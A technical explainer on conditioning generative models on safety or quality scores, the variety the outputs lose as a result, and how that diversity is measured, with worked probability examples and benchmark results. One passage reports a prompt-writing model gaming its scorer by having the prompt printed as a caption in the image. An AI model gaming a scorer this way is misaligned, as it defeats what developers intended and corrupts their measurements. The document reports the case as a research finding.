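# Conditioning a Generative Model on a Safety or Quality Score While Keeping Its Outputs Diverse

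## Score-conditioned generation and how variety is measured

Score-conditioned generation steers a generative model, an AI system that writes text or draws pictures, toward outputs with a chosen score. The developer specifies the score, and the model returns outputs that an automatic rater should give that score, such as a reply that a toxicity detector would rate as harmless or a picture that a model of human taste would rate 8 out of 10. This can make the outputs less varied. For example, a model that has learned what harmless replies look like may give nearly the same one each time. Some variety is lost because fewer outputs meet the request. The rest of the loss comes from sparse training data, the sampling method, or rater errors. Distinguishing these causes requires describing the model as a probability distribution and measuring the variety of its outputs.

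### Models as distributions

A generative model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible output y given a prompt x. It generates outputs by sampling from this distribution, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. The distribution without a requested score is the model's base distribution for that prompt.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *CTRL* (Keskar et al., 2019) describes how the model learns the probability of each token given the tokens before it, then generates text by sampling from those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Setting the temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, while top-p sampling with p = 0.9 draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

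Most image generators are diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model starts from an array of random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Developers train it by adding noise to real images and having the network estimate the noise they added. A flow model learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which the array should move at each point on the way from noise to image. In both, the text prompt is a further input, and the random starting array makes one picture differ from the next. Calculating the probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually judge variety from samples.

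### Scorers and target scores

A scorer is a classifier, reward model or rule that gives each output one number, the score. A toxicity classifier estimates the chance, from 0 to 1, that people would find a text toxic; subtracting the estimate from 1 gives a score on which higher means safer. An aesthetic predictor predicts how people would rate an image's looks. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) use one called LAION-Aesthetics V2 in *T-DIG*, a system for varying generated images. Its score, they note, does not depend on the prompt, so an attractive image can score well even if it shows the wrong thing.

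The target score is the score that the user requests at generation time. With s(y) for the score of output y and t for the target, an ideal system would sample from

$$p(y \mid x,\, s(y)=t) \;=\; \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(y)=t]}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(y')=t]}$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 for outputs with the requested score and 0 for all others. The formula keeps the outputs that have the score, drops the rest, and rescales what is left so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the score-conditional distribution. A range of scores works the same way.

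### Four uses of a score

In filtering, the developer scores the candidate training examples and drops those below a cut-off before training the model. Khanuja and colleagues, for instance, had a language model screen 103,672 image prompts for unsafe content, named real people and other defects, and kept 79.9% of them. A model trained on filtered data has no setting for the score, so anyone who wants a different cut-off has to train again.

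Conditional training keeps the low-scoring examples and labels every example with its score. For text, the label is often a control token, a special token placed before the text that represents the score or its range. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label, and the user sets the label at generation time.

In selection, the developer draws several outputs from an unchanged model, scores them and returns the best. Scaling Group Inference, a similar method that Khanuja and colleagues used as a baseline, starts from 128 candidate images and progressively prunes them to a small set whose members match the prompt and differ from one another. The pruning required between 3.3 and 21.9 times as much computation as drawing the set directly.

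Optimising changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models, does this with a reward model as the scorer. The model learns to increase whatever the scorer measures, which may not be quite what the developer wanted. When Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model to write image prompts, they found it could raise the measured match between prompt and picture by having the prompt printed as a caption inside the image. They added a penalty based on predicted human preference to discourage this.

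The labels first used for conditioning were mostly not scores. For *CTRL*, Keskar and colleagues put a control code in front of each training text, so that the model learned the distribution of texts given the code. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes, one of which, Reviews, could take a rating. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which proposed a different steering method, used CTRL as a baseline, producing positive text with the Reviews code and a high rating, and negative text with a low rating. In the same year Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring high reward, whereas the upside-down version trains a network on recorded behaviour to take a desired reward as input and output the actions that led to it. The decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced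 in 2021, applied this idea using the architecture of language models. It treats rewards, states and actions as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next action given the total reward still to come. A language model can be conditioned on a target score in the same way, with a scorer's number in place of the reward and words in place of the actions.

### What diversity means

Diversity has several parts, and a single number mixes them. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses Stirling's (2007) division of diversity into variety (how many categories are present), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). If nine of ten answers to "Write a metaphor about time" compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, the variety is two and the balance is poor. In mode collapse, outputs concentrate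 on a few categories even though other acceptable ones exist.

Within-prompt diversity is variety among several outputs for the same prompt, and across-prompt diversity is variety among outputs for different prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question would have no within-prompt diversity, but its answers to a thousand different questions would still look varied. Conversely, an image model might vary the scene freely for each prompt but render every scene in the same glossy style. A single user would notice low within-prompt diversity only by asking a question again, but a million users who ask the same question would all get much the same answer.

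### Measures and their blind spots

Entropy is the oldest measure. For outputs with probabilities p(y) it is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

and its exponential is an effective number: an entropy of log 5 corresponds to five equally likely outputs. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as one output. Suppose fifty answers all compare time to a river, each in its own words. Counted as strings they have an entropy of log 50, the highest that fifty answers can reach; counted as ideas they have an entropy of zero. Token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, has the same weakness, since a free choice between "flows", "runs" and "drifts" adds entropy at every step without adding a thought.

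Counting ideas requires someone or something to label them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the metaphors for time in 750 answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the effective number of metaphors was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number fell to 1.86. Both figures are correct, but they suggest quite different amounts of variety to a reader who wants one metaphor.

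Surface measures avoid the labelling by counting words. Distinct-n divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU, which *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses alongside a meaning-based measure, computes how much the responses to one prompt overlap in words and phrases, so a lower value means more variety. Both take little compute, but they fail on easy cases, and random strings of words would score very well on them. "Time is a river", "hours flow like water" and "our days run downstream" contain nine word pairs, all distinct, so the set gets the maximum distinct-2 score even though it expresses a single idea. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas but share two of their three word pairs. Su and colleagues class these measures as capturing surface variation only.

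The Vendi score replaces word counts with any similarity function the user chooses. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it for n items through a matrix K whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of items i and j, with 1 for identical items. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to one, so the expression is again the exponential of an entropy and can be read as the effective number of different items. Three items with no similarity to each other have three eigenvalues of 1/3 and a score of 3. Three identical items have a score of 1. If two items are identical and the third has no similarity to them, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. If the first two instead have a similarity of 0.8, the score rises to 2.35.

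The Vendi score depends on the similarity function. For text and images, this is usually the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that similar items are close together. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt with different ideas typically have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 in a widely used OpenAI embedding. If every pair in the three-item example has a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 1.89. Three different ideas then score the same as two identical items and one unrelated item. Absolute Vendi scores for short answers therefore mean little, though comparisons under a fixed embedding and sample size can still be informative.

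Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, the evenness across topics, or the number of broader domains, one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The mean rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for graph entropy, the best measure. For mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in the field, the correlation was about half what it had been on simulated data. No measure responded to only one component, so we cannot tell from a rise in any of these scores whether a model has produced new kinds of output or spread its outputs more evenly over the old ones. The test used large collections of sentences, so its ranking of the measures may not hold for ten answers to one prompt.

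The choice of embedding also determines which differences count. Su and colleagues used an embedding built for style, so they could not measure diversity of meaning. Khanuja and colleagues faced the same problem with images, where one user may want different dog breeds and another different camera angles. They computed the Vendi score from embeddings tied to the aspect the user named and rescaled it from 0 to 1. On this scale, CADS, a general diversity method that adds noise to the encoded prompt, raised variety along the requested aspect by 0.08 to 0.17, while their own trained system raised it by 0.14 to 0.26. On general-purpose measures, CADS scored close to their system or, for some models, higher.

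For image distributions, the usual measure of variety is recall. Researchers embed a reference set of real images and a set of generated ones, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the generated images cover. Precision is the share of generated images that look like reference images. Recall doesn't measure how often the model generates each kind of image, so a few pictures can cover a region that the model almost never visits. In an example from Friedman and Dieng with three models of cat photographs, a diffusion model had the best precision (0.63) and the best recall (0.52) but the lowest Vendi score, a measure of variety. It scored 13.09, against 13.55 and 14.91 for the other two models and 15.12 for the real photographs. Friedman and Dieng suggest that the diffusion model may produce many near-duplicates. The Vendi score uses no reference set, so pure noise can score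 high, and they advise pairing it with a measure of quality.

When a model is conditioned on a score, a fair test of recall compares its outputs only with reference images that have the requested score. If the reference set included images of every aesthetic rating and the user asked for the top tenth, recall would fall even if the model followed the condition perfectly.

### Benchmarks for language models

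*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt. The researchers wrote 100 of its 1,100 prompts ("Tell me a riddle", "List a capital city in Africa") and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times at temperature 1. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so changing only the character names in a story doesn't count. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs uses this rule to sort the ten answers into groups, and the number of groups is the "distinct" score. On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with people 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so the counts are approximate.

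A second figure combines novelty with quality:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = 0.8^{\,i-1}$$

Here uᵢ is a quality grade from 1 to 10 derived from a reward model, nᵢ is 1 if answer i is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and 0.8 is the assumed chance that the user asks for another answer. Repeats score zero, and later answers count for less because fewer users reach them.

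Of the twenty models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest distinct answers, 1.76 out of ten, while GPT-4o gave 2.88. In the Llama 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters gave 6.74 and the one with 405 billion gave only 3.20. Despite its greater variety, the small model had lower utility, 2.81 against 3.39 for the large one. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than the three leading models they were compared with did under repeated sampling. When those models could see their earlier answers and were asked for a different one, they roughly matched the humans. This suggests that the models could produce other answers but seldom did so in independent samples.

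All twenty models are from early 2025 or before. A more recent comparison, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), finds a similar pattern on the other large benchmark, Infinity-Chat, where diversity correlates at −0.59 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, assembled Infinity-Chat from 26,070 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. For 100 of these questions, they drew 50 answers per question from each of more than 70 models and computed the average cosine similarity among the answers. In 79% of cases, the average for a single model exceeded 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family produced the same social-media motto word for word. They also collected 31,250 human judgements and found that reward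 models agree less well with people when the answers are of similar quality, which is where a scorer would have to accept different answers to the same question.

Researchers disagree about how much repetition these similarity scores show. Jiang and colleagues compare them with random pairs of answers from the whole pool, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but describe that range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs already exceed 0.8. The benchmark's same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so there is real repetition, but less than the raw scores suggest. Repetition also occurs in newer models, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in a pool that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1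 Pro. Neither team has a human sample to show how often people also give similar answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that embedding spread can increase much more than the variety of ideas. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank, a relative of the Vendi score, estimates how many directions the embedded answers use. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that their test could not distinguish from chance.

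## What an exact condition on a score does to variety

Conditioning on a score can reduce variety because fewer outputs meet the request. This loss depends only on the base distribution and on which outputs get which scores, so we can calculate it exactly.

For example, suppose that for one prompt a model produces A and B with probability 0.30 each, C and D with 0.15 each, and E and F with 0.05 each. A and B score 0.5, C and D score 0.8, E scores 0.9 and F scores 1.0, so the most likely outputs have the lowest scores. The mean score is 0.635. The entropy is 2.30 bits, about the same as for 4.9 equally likely outputs.

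### Outputs with equal scores keep their odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an output y once we know that its score is t. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out:

$$p(y \mid t) = \frac{p(t \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(t)}$$

A deterministic scorer always gives the same output the same score, so p(t | y) is either 1 or 0 and the result is the score-conditional distribution. For two outputs that both have the score t, the shared terms cancel:

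$$\frac{p(y_1 \mid t)}{p(y_2 \mid t)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}$$

If a user asks for a score of 0.8, C and D go from 0.15 each to 0.50 each and remain equally likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The condition removes every reply that contains a curse and raises the probability of every other reply by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of the permitted replies don't change.

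The condition also preserves any narrowness in the base distribution. If a model writes one sentence about time as a river eighty times as often as an equally scored sentence about time as a thief, it will still do so after conditioning. But this ratio is preserved only between individual outputs with the same score, so the balance between ideas can change. Suppose half of a model's metaphors describe time as a river and half as a thief, and the scorer gives its top mark to 10% of the river sentences and 1% of the thief sentences. River sentences then outnumber thief sentences ten to one among those with the top mark.

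Conditioning on the verdict of a noisy scorer, such as a single human reader, changes the odds between outputs gradually. Suppose each score in the six-output example is the chance that a random reader would accept that output, and we condition on one reader having accepted it. The probabilities of A and B fall only from 0.30 to 0.24 each, and the mean score rises from 0.635 to 0.68. Conditioning on one reader's acceptance is therefore a much weaker requirement than conditioning on a score of 1.0.

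### How much entropy a condition removes

Let X be the output and S its score. Since the output determines the score, the probability of an output is the probability of its score times its probability given that score. Taking logarithms, averaging over all outputs and changing the sign gives

$$H(X) = H(S) + \sum_t P(S=t)\,H(X \mid S=t)$$

The sum is the average entropy left once we fix the score, with each score weighted by how often the base model produces it. The average loss is therefore H(S), the entropy of the scores. In the example, the scores have an entropy of 1.40 bits, which leaves 0.90 bits on average.

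Developers often sort scores into bins before training. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model trained on pictures labelled by seven reward models, with each reward's scores divided into bins that hold equal numbers of training images. For one score with B equally filled bins, H(S) is log B, so the average loss is 1 bit with two bins and 3.32 bits with ten. Finer control over the score therefore reduces variety more. Bins that are equally full across the whole dataset may be very uneven for a single prompt. The average loss for that prompt is then below log B, although its top bin may be almost empty.

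Conditioning on a particular bin can also remove far more entropy than the average across bins. A model might answer a question with the same stock refusal half of the time and otherwise choose evenly among 1,024 different answers, which gives an entropy of 6 bits. If the refusal fills one bin and the answers fill the other, the average loss is 1 bit. A harmlessness scorer might put the refusal in the top bin, and conditioning on that bin would then remove all 6 bits. The entropy would instead rise to 10 bits if the top bin held the answers, as it might with a helpfulness scorer.

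### Three ways to ask for a high score

A request for a high score can mean a fixed value, a top percentile or an exponential tilt. These three give quite different results in the six-output example.

An exact condition makes the user pick a single score. A request for exactly 1.0 leaves only F, so the entropy is zero. A request for exactly 0.8 leaves C and D and rules out E and F, even though both E and F score higher. The user also has to know which values are realistic, since 0.8 may be ordinary for one prompt and very rare for another.

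With a percentile, the model samples from the top fraction q of its own outputs. AI safety researchers call such a sampler a quantilizer. It keeps the highest-scoring outputs until their base probabilities add up to q, then divides each of those probabilities by q. If the cut falls between two scores, the KL divergence from the base distribution is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{kept}} \frac{p(y)}{q}\,\log\frac{p(y)/q}{p(y)} = \log\frac{1}{q}$$

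The result does not depend on how many outputs there are or how far apart their scores are. In the example, the top 40% are C, D, E and F, the outputs with scores of at least 0.8. The KL divergence is 1.32 bits, but the entropy falls by only 0.48 bits, to 1.81. The two figures would be equal if all outputs were equally likely at the start. They differ here because the cut removes the two most common outputs and keeps four rarer ones.

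A stricter cut can leave more variety. The top 20% consists of E, F and a third of the probability of C and D. After rescaling, each of the four has a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is 2 bits. (The KL divergence is 1.53 bits rather than log 5, or 2.32 bits, because this cut splits a group of tied outputs.) The top 10% contains only E and F, so the entropy falls to 1 bit.

A percentile cut that keeps the top fraction q of outputs makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which guarantees some variety when that distribution is broad. If no answer has a base probability above one in a million, no answer in the top 1% can have a probability above one in 10,000, so the entropy is at least 13.3 bits. These answers could still be different wordings of the same idea, since an idea that makes up 1% of the base outputs could fill the whole top 1%.

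The exponential tilt has no cut. It multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows with the score:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta s(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\beta s(y')}$$

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a recent account of the same formula, points out that the tilt stays within the base model's support, so it can't produce anything the base model couldn't. The table compares the three kinds of request.

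| Request | A, B (each) | C, D (each) | E | F | Mean score | Entropy (bits) | KL from base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.635 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| At least 0.8 (top 40%) | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.838 | 1.81 | 1.32 |
| Exactly 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Tilt, β = 3 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.731 | 2.54 | 0.21 |
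| Tilt, β = 10 | 0.018 | 0.180 | 0.163 | 0.442 | 0.894 | 2.04 | 1.62 |
| Tilt, β = 50 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.06 | 4.26 |

With β = 10, the tilt has both a higher mean score and a higher entropy than the cut at 0.8, but it still produces A or B in 3.6% of samples. Those samples would only be occasional dull pictures if the score measures aesthetics, but if it measures safety, they could be the ones the developer most wanted to exclude, and a hard cut may be worth the lost variety.

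The tilt is also more sensitive to extreme scores than the percentile cut is. If we add a seventh output, G, with a base probability of one in a million and a score of 2.0, it makes up 16% of the samples at β = 10. In the top 10%, it could make up at most one in 100,000. If G's score is wrong, the tilt amplifies that error much more than the percentile cut does.

### The tilt as a mixture and as an optimum

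The tilt is also a weighted mixture of score-conditional distributions. To see this, split the base probability of y into the probability of its score, t = s(y), and its probability given that score:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{P(S=t)\,e^{\beta t}}{Z}\; p(y \mid t)$$

The fraction depends only on the score, so we can sample from the tilt by first drawing a score from the tilted distribution of scores and then drawing an output with that score. Outputs with equal scores keep their odds relative to each other, as they do under an exact condition.

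The mixture explains why the entropy rises to 2.54 bits at β = 3. In the base distribution, outputs with a score of 0.5 have 60% of the probability. The mild tilt at β = 3 spreads the probability more evenly over the four scores, which adds 0.37 bits to H(S), while the average entropy within a score falls by only 0.13 bits. At β = 50, nearly all the probability is on F, the only output with a score of 1.0.

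*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses the two steps to get expert play from an agent trained on a mix of expert and non-expert games. The agent's network predicts how likely each future return (total reward still to come) is from the current position. At every step, the method adds a bonus proportional to the return to that return's log-probability, samples a new target from the resulting distribution, and then samples an action given the target. This favours high but plausible returns without anyone choosing a target by hand. A language model could do the same before every token, and if its predictions were exact, its complete answers would still follow the tilt.

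The tilt also solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning, where a developer wants a distribution π with a high mean score that stays close to the base distribution p. The usual objective subtracts a KL penalty from the mean score:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

(Many papers, including the one by Korbak and colleagues, write β for the penalty weight, which is 1/β here.) Rearranging the definition of the tilt gives s(y) = (1/β)[log(p_β(y)/p(y)) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective makes p cancel:

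$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta)\Big]$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π is the tilt. In the example, with β = 10 and the KL divergence in natural logarithms, the objective is 0.782 for the tilt, 0.746 for the cut at 0.8, 0.700 for F alone and 0.635 for the base distribution. It also follows that no other distribution with the tilt's mean score of 0.894 is as close to the base.

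In theory, then, KL-penalised training and score conditioning both sample from score-conditional distributions and differ only in how much weight they give each score. Without the penalty, the best solution would produce F every time. Korbak and colleagues describe the tilt as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If the score is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the tilt is exactly the base distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive, like the condition on one reader's acceptance above. They argue that this Bayesian view explains why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and diverse.

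Several replies to the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* question whether the base distribution deserves this role. One commenter argues that a model should usually give the output that looks best, so in many uses its entropy should go to zero. In this commenter's view, someone who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly, since staying close to web text is an indirect way to get it. Another commenter replies that staying close to the base distribution protects against bad feedback, and that staying close to existing data is a principled aim for a model meant to predict the world. The post's author attributes the disagreement to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

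The derivation supports part of each position. The penalty preserves the base model's odds among equally good outputs, but it can't add variety that the base model lacks. A score that rates each output separately also can't reward a set of ten outputs for differing from one another.

### The diversity theorem in MIRO

Dufour and colleagues claim more for conditioning than these results support. They state in their diversity theorem that a model trained on all score levels recovers the full data distribution, preserves the entropy of the data, and lets users choose how much diversity to trade for quality.

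The first two parts concern the average over all scores. If a model has learned the right distribution for every score, mixing those distributions in proportion to how common the scores are gives back the original data. This is the law of total probability, and it would hold even if the scorer assigned numbers at random. In the six-output example, mixing the four score-conditional distributions with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 restores the full 2.30 bits. But a user who asks for a score of 1.0 still gets F every time. MIRO conditions on the top bin for all seven rewards by default, and recovering the original data on average doesn't guarantee variety under that condition.

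The theorem's comparison also unfairly favours conditioning over reinforcement learning. Dufour and colleagues compare the conditioned model's average over all scores with the tilted distribution that KL-penalised training aims for, which already favours high scores. It would be fairer to compare the tilt with the model conditioned on the top score. In the example, the tilt with β = 10 has 2.04 bits of entropy, while the model conditioned on the top score has none. They also state that tilting always lowers entropy unless the reward is constant. Their proof equates the tilt's entropy with the base entropy minus the KL divergence, which holds for a uniform base distribution but not in general. At β = 3 that would give 2.08 bits, but the true value is 2.54, which is higher than the base entropy. Conditioning does have the practical advantage that a user can later ask the same model for a lower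 score without retraining it.

In the third part, Dufour and colleagues state that entropy is lower at the highest score than at the lowest. This depends on the assumption that high-scoring images vary less than low-scoring ones. They argue that attractive images share features such as balanced lighting and coherent colours, whereas bad images can be blurred, badly composed or of the wrong thing. That is plausible for aesthetic ratings. They say the assumption would fail only for adversarial reward functions designed to break it, and that these do not occur in practice.

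But ordinary scorers could break the assumption too. One example is the helpfulness scorer that puts one stock refusal below 1,024 real answers. An image collection could contain thousands of nearly identical "image not available" placeholders, and an aesthetic predictor might well rate them lowest. An originality scorer would score the familiar river metaphor low and many unrelated metaphors high. In each case, the low-scoring outputs are more alike than the high-scoring ones. The assumption also requires every combination of the seven scores to occur for every caption, which is hard to believe when some of the rewards conflict.

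Even where the assumption holds, it is not enough for the proof. Variance sets an upper limit on entropy, so a lower variance lowers the limit but not necessarily the entropy. For example, two tight clusters far apart can have a larger variance and a lower entropy than one broad cloud. Dufour and colleagues therefore also assume that the distributions at different scores have similar shapes.

The paper's own illustration doesn't meet the assumption either. It has several equally wide clusters of images, and the reward is highest at the centre of one of them. The conditioned model learns to produce one cluster for each score. The assumption requires the variance to differ between at least some scores, but here it is the same for all of them, and entropy doesn't fall as the score rises. A request for the top score returns a single cluster, which is also what reinforcement learning produces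 as its penalty weakens, according to the paper.

Before training a conditional model, a developer can test the assumption by drawing many outputs from the base model for one prompt, sorting them by score into groups of equal size, and comparing how varied the groups are.

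## Training a model to follow a score label

We can calculate a score-conditional distribution exactly for six outputs with known probabilities, but a real model has to learn it from labelled examples. The variety of its outputs depends on the training data as well as the condition, because the model can learn little about a label that has few examples.

### The training procedure

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used conditional training to build small language models from scratch. They first had a scorer rate every segment of the training data. A segment can be a document, a sentence or a line of code. Short segments give more precise labels, since one insult hardly changes the average score of a long article. Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity by sentence and code by line.

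The developer then divides the scores into bins and labels each segment with its bin. Korbak and colleagues used two bins separated by a threshold, and put a "good" or "bad" control token in front of each segment. They left a random 1% of segments without a token. This moved the model's outputs slightly closer to those of GPT-3, a much larger model, while barely worsening the model's scores.

The training loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining. The control tokens are part of the text the model learns to predict, and the loss does not use a reward.

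To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token and lets the model continue. For prose, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so the model couldn't switch to "bad" partway through. For code, they blocked only the "bad" token, so the model could write "good" before each new line, and they deleted those tokens afterwards.

To see why this teaches the model the right distribution, let c be the label, y the text, p the distribution of the training data and π the model. The average loss on the text is

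$$\sum_c P(c)\Big[H(Y \mid c) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid c)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy term does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the data under every label. If we label as "good" those of the six outputs in the earlier example that score at least 0.8, a perfectly trained model given the label "good" would produce the same distribution as the cut at 0.8.

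The method is weak on rare labels because the formula weights an error under label c by P(c), the share of the training data with that label. If one example in a thousand has the top label, the model can represent that label badly with little effect on the loss, even though it may be the only label users request.

### Ways to write the label

The simplest format uses two control tokens, one for "good" and one for "bad". The model has to learn only two new symbols, and each has plenty of examples unless the threshold between them is extreme. But the user can't request anything between good and bad.

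Quantile tokens allow more levels. The developer sorts the examples by score, cuts the list into groups of equal size and gives each group its own token. Every token then has the same number of training examples. The tokens represent rank rather than a fixed score, so the top fifth of a very toxic collection may still be fairly toxic. The tokens also start out unrelated, so the model has to learn from the data that the fourth group lies between the third and the fifth.

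Other developers write the label as ordinary text. SteerLM, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a chat model on prompts that list several attributes of the answer, such as quality and humour, each followed by a number. A separate model, trained on human ratings, predicts these attributes to label the rest of the training data. Users can then edit the numbers in the prompt. NVIDIA presented SteerLM as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, not as a way to increase variety, and judged it on the quality of its answers.

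A text label can also consist of words alone, without a number. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes a project in which a labelling model reads about 2,000 words at a time and writes descriptive tags and a short synopsis to put in front of that passage. Users and auditors can read such tags, whereas the reward model behind a commercial chatbot is usually secret. In a toy example, one set of tags produced a helpful chatbot and another produced a very unhelpful one. Rallio gives no measurements of how reliably the models follow the tags or how much their outputs vary.

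A continuous embedding avoids dividing scores into bins. A small network converts the score into a list of numbers, which the model receives as an additional input. Similar scores get similar embeddings, so examples with a score of 0.79 also help the model learn what examples with a score of 0.80 are like. If each bin had its own token, two such examples on either side of a bin boundary would have unrelated labels.

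### What coarse bins hide and fine bins lack

A coarse bin mixes outputs that the user may want to distinguish. In the six-output example, the "good" label covers scores from 0.8 to 1.0, but three quarters of its probability belongs to outputs with a score of 0.8. A user who asks for "good" will get a 1.0 only one time in eight. Large datasets often have the same problem, because very high scores tend to be rarer than those just above the threshold.

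A coarse label can also be stricter than it sounds. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.00056, so a sentence counted as "good" only if the classifier rated it as almost certainly harmless. For personal information, they set the threshold at zero, and their detector looked for names of people, places and organisations as well as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. A sentence was therefore not "good" if the detector found any name in it, which excludes a lot of harmless writing.

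Finer bins give the user more control but leave fewer examples under each label. Korbak and colleagues used 1.95 million documents for toxicity, which would give 195,000 per label with ten equal bins and 1,950 with a thousand. Any one subject has far fewer examples per label. If one document in 10,000 is about beekeeping, the collection has 195 such documents, or about 20 per label with ten bins and two with a hundred.

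Having few training examples under a label can reduce variety even when the true distribution is broad. A model that only reproduces the n examples under a label has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 examples and 1 bit for two. Real models produce more varied outputs because they use the same weights for every label and can apply what they learned about a topic under one label to another. How well this works depends on the model and the data, so we can't predict how varied the outputs will be from the score-conditional distribution alone.

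### A test on three tasks

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using scores. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For two tasks, avoiding toxicity and avoiding personal information, the text came from the Pile, a public collection of documents. The third task, writing Python code that follows the standard style guide, used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

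The alternatives treat low-scoring text in different ways:

- Filtering discards documents whose average score is below a threshold and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training keeps the low-scoring segments but lowers the probability of the tokens in them.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so high-scoring text counts for more.
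- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt. Mean toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about one thirteenth as high. Conditional training had the lowest mean toxicity of all the methods, and its outputs were the closest to GPT-3's among the methods that used scores. Filtering was competitive and gave the best scores for code style, but on code and personal information its outputs were further from GPT-3's than those of any other method. The two weighted losses improved the scores only slightly.

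Conditional training also worked better when it started early. For personal information, the mean number of detected items per character was 0.0013 when conditional training ran from the beginning, compared with 0.0018 when the researchers trained an ordinary model on half of the data and then fine-tuned it with scores, and 0.0023 when the fine-tuning run was shorter.

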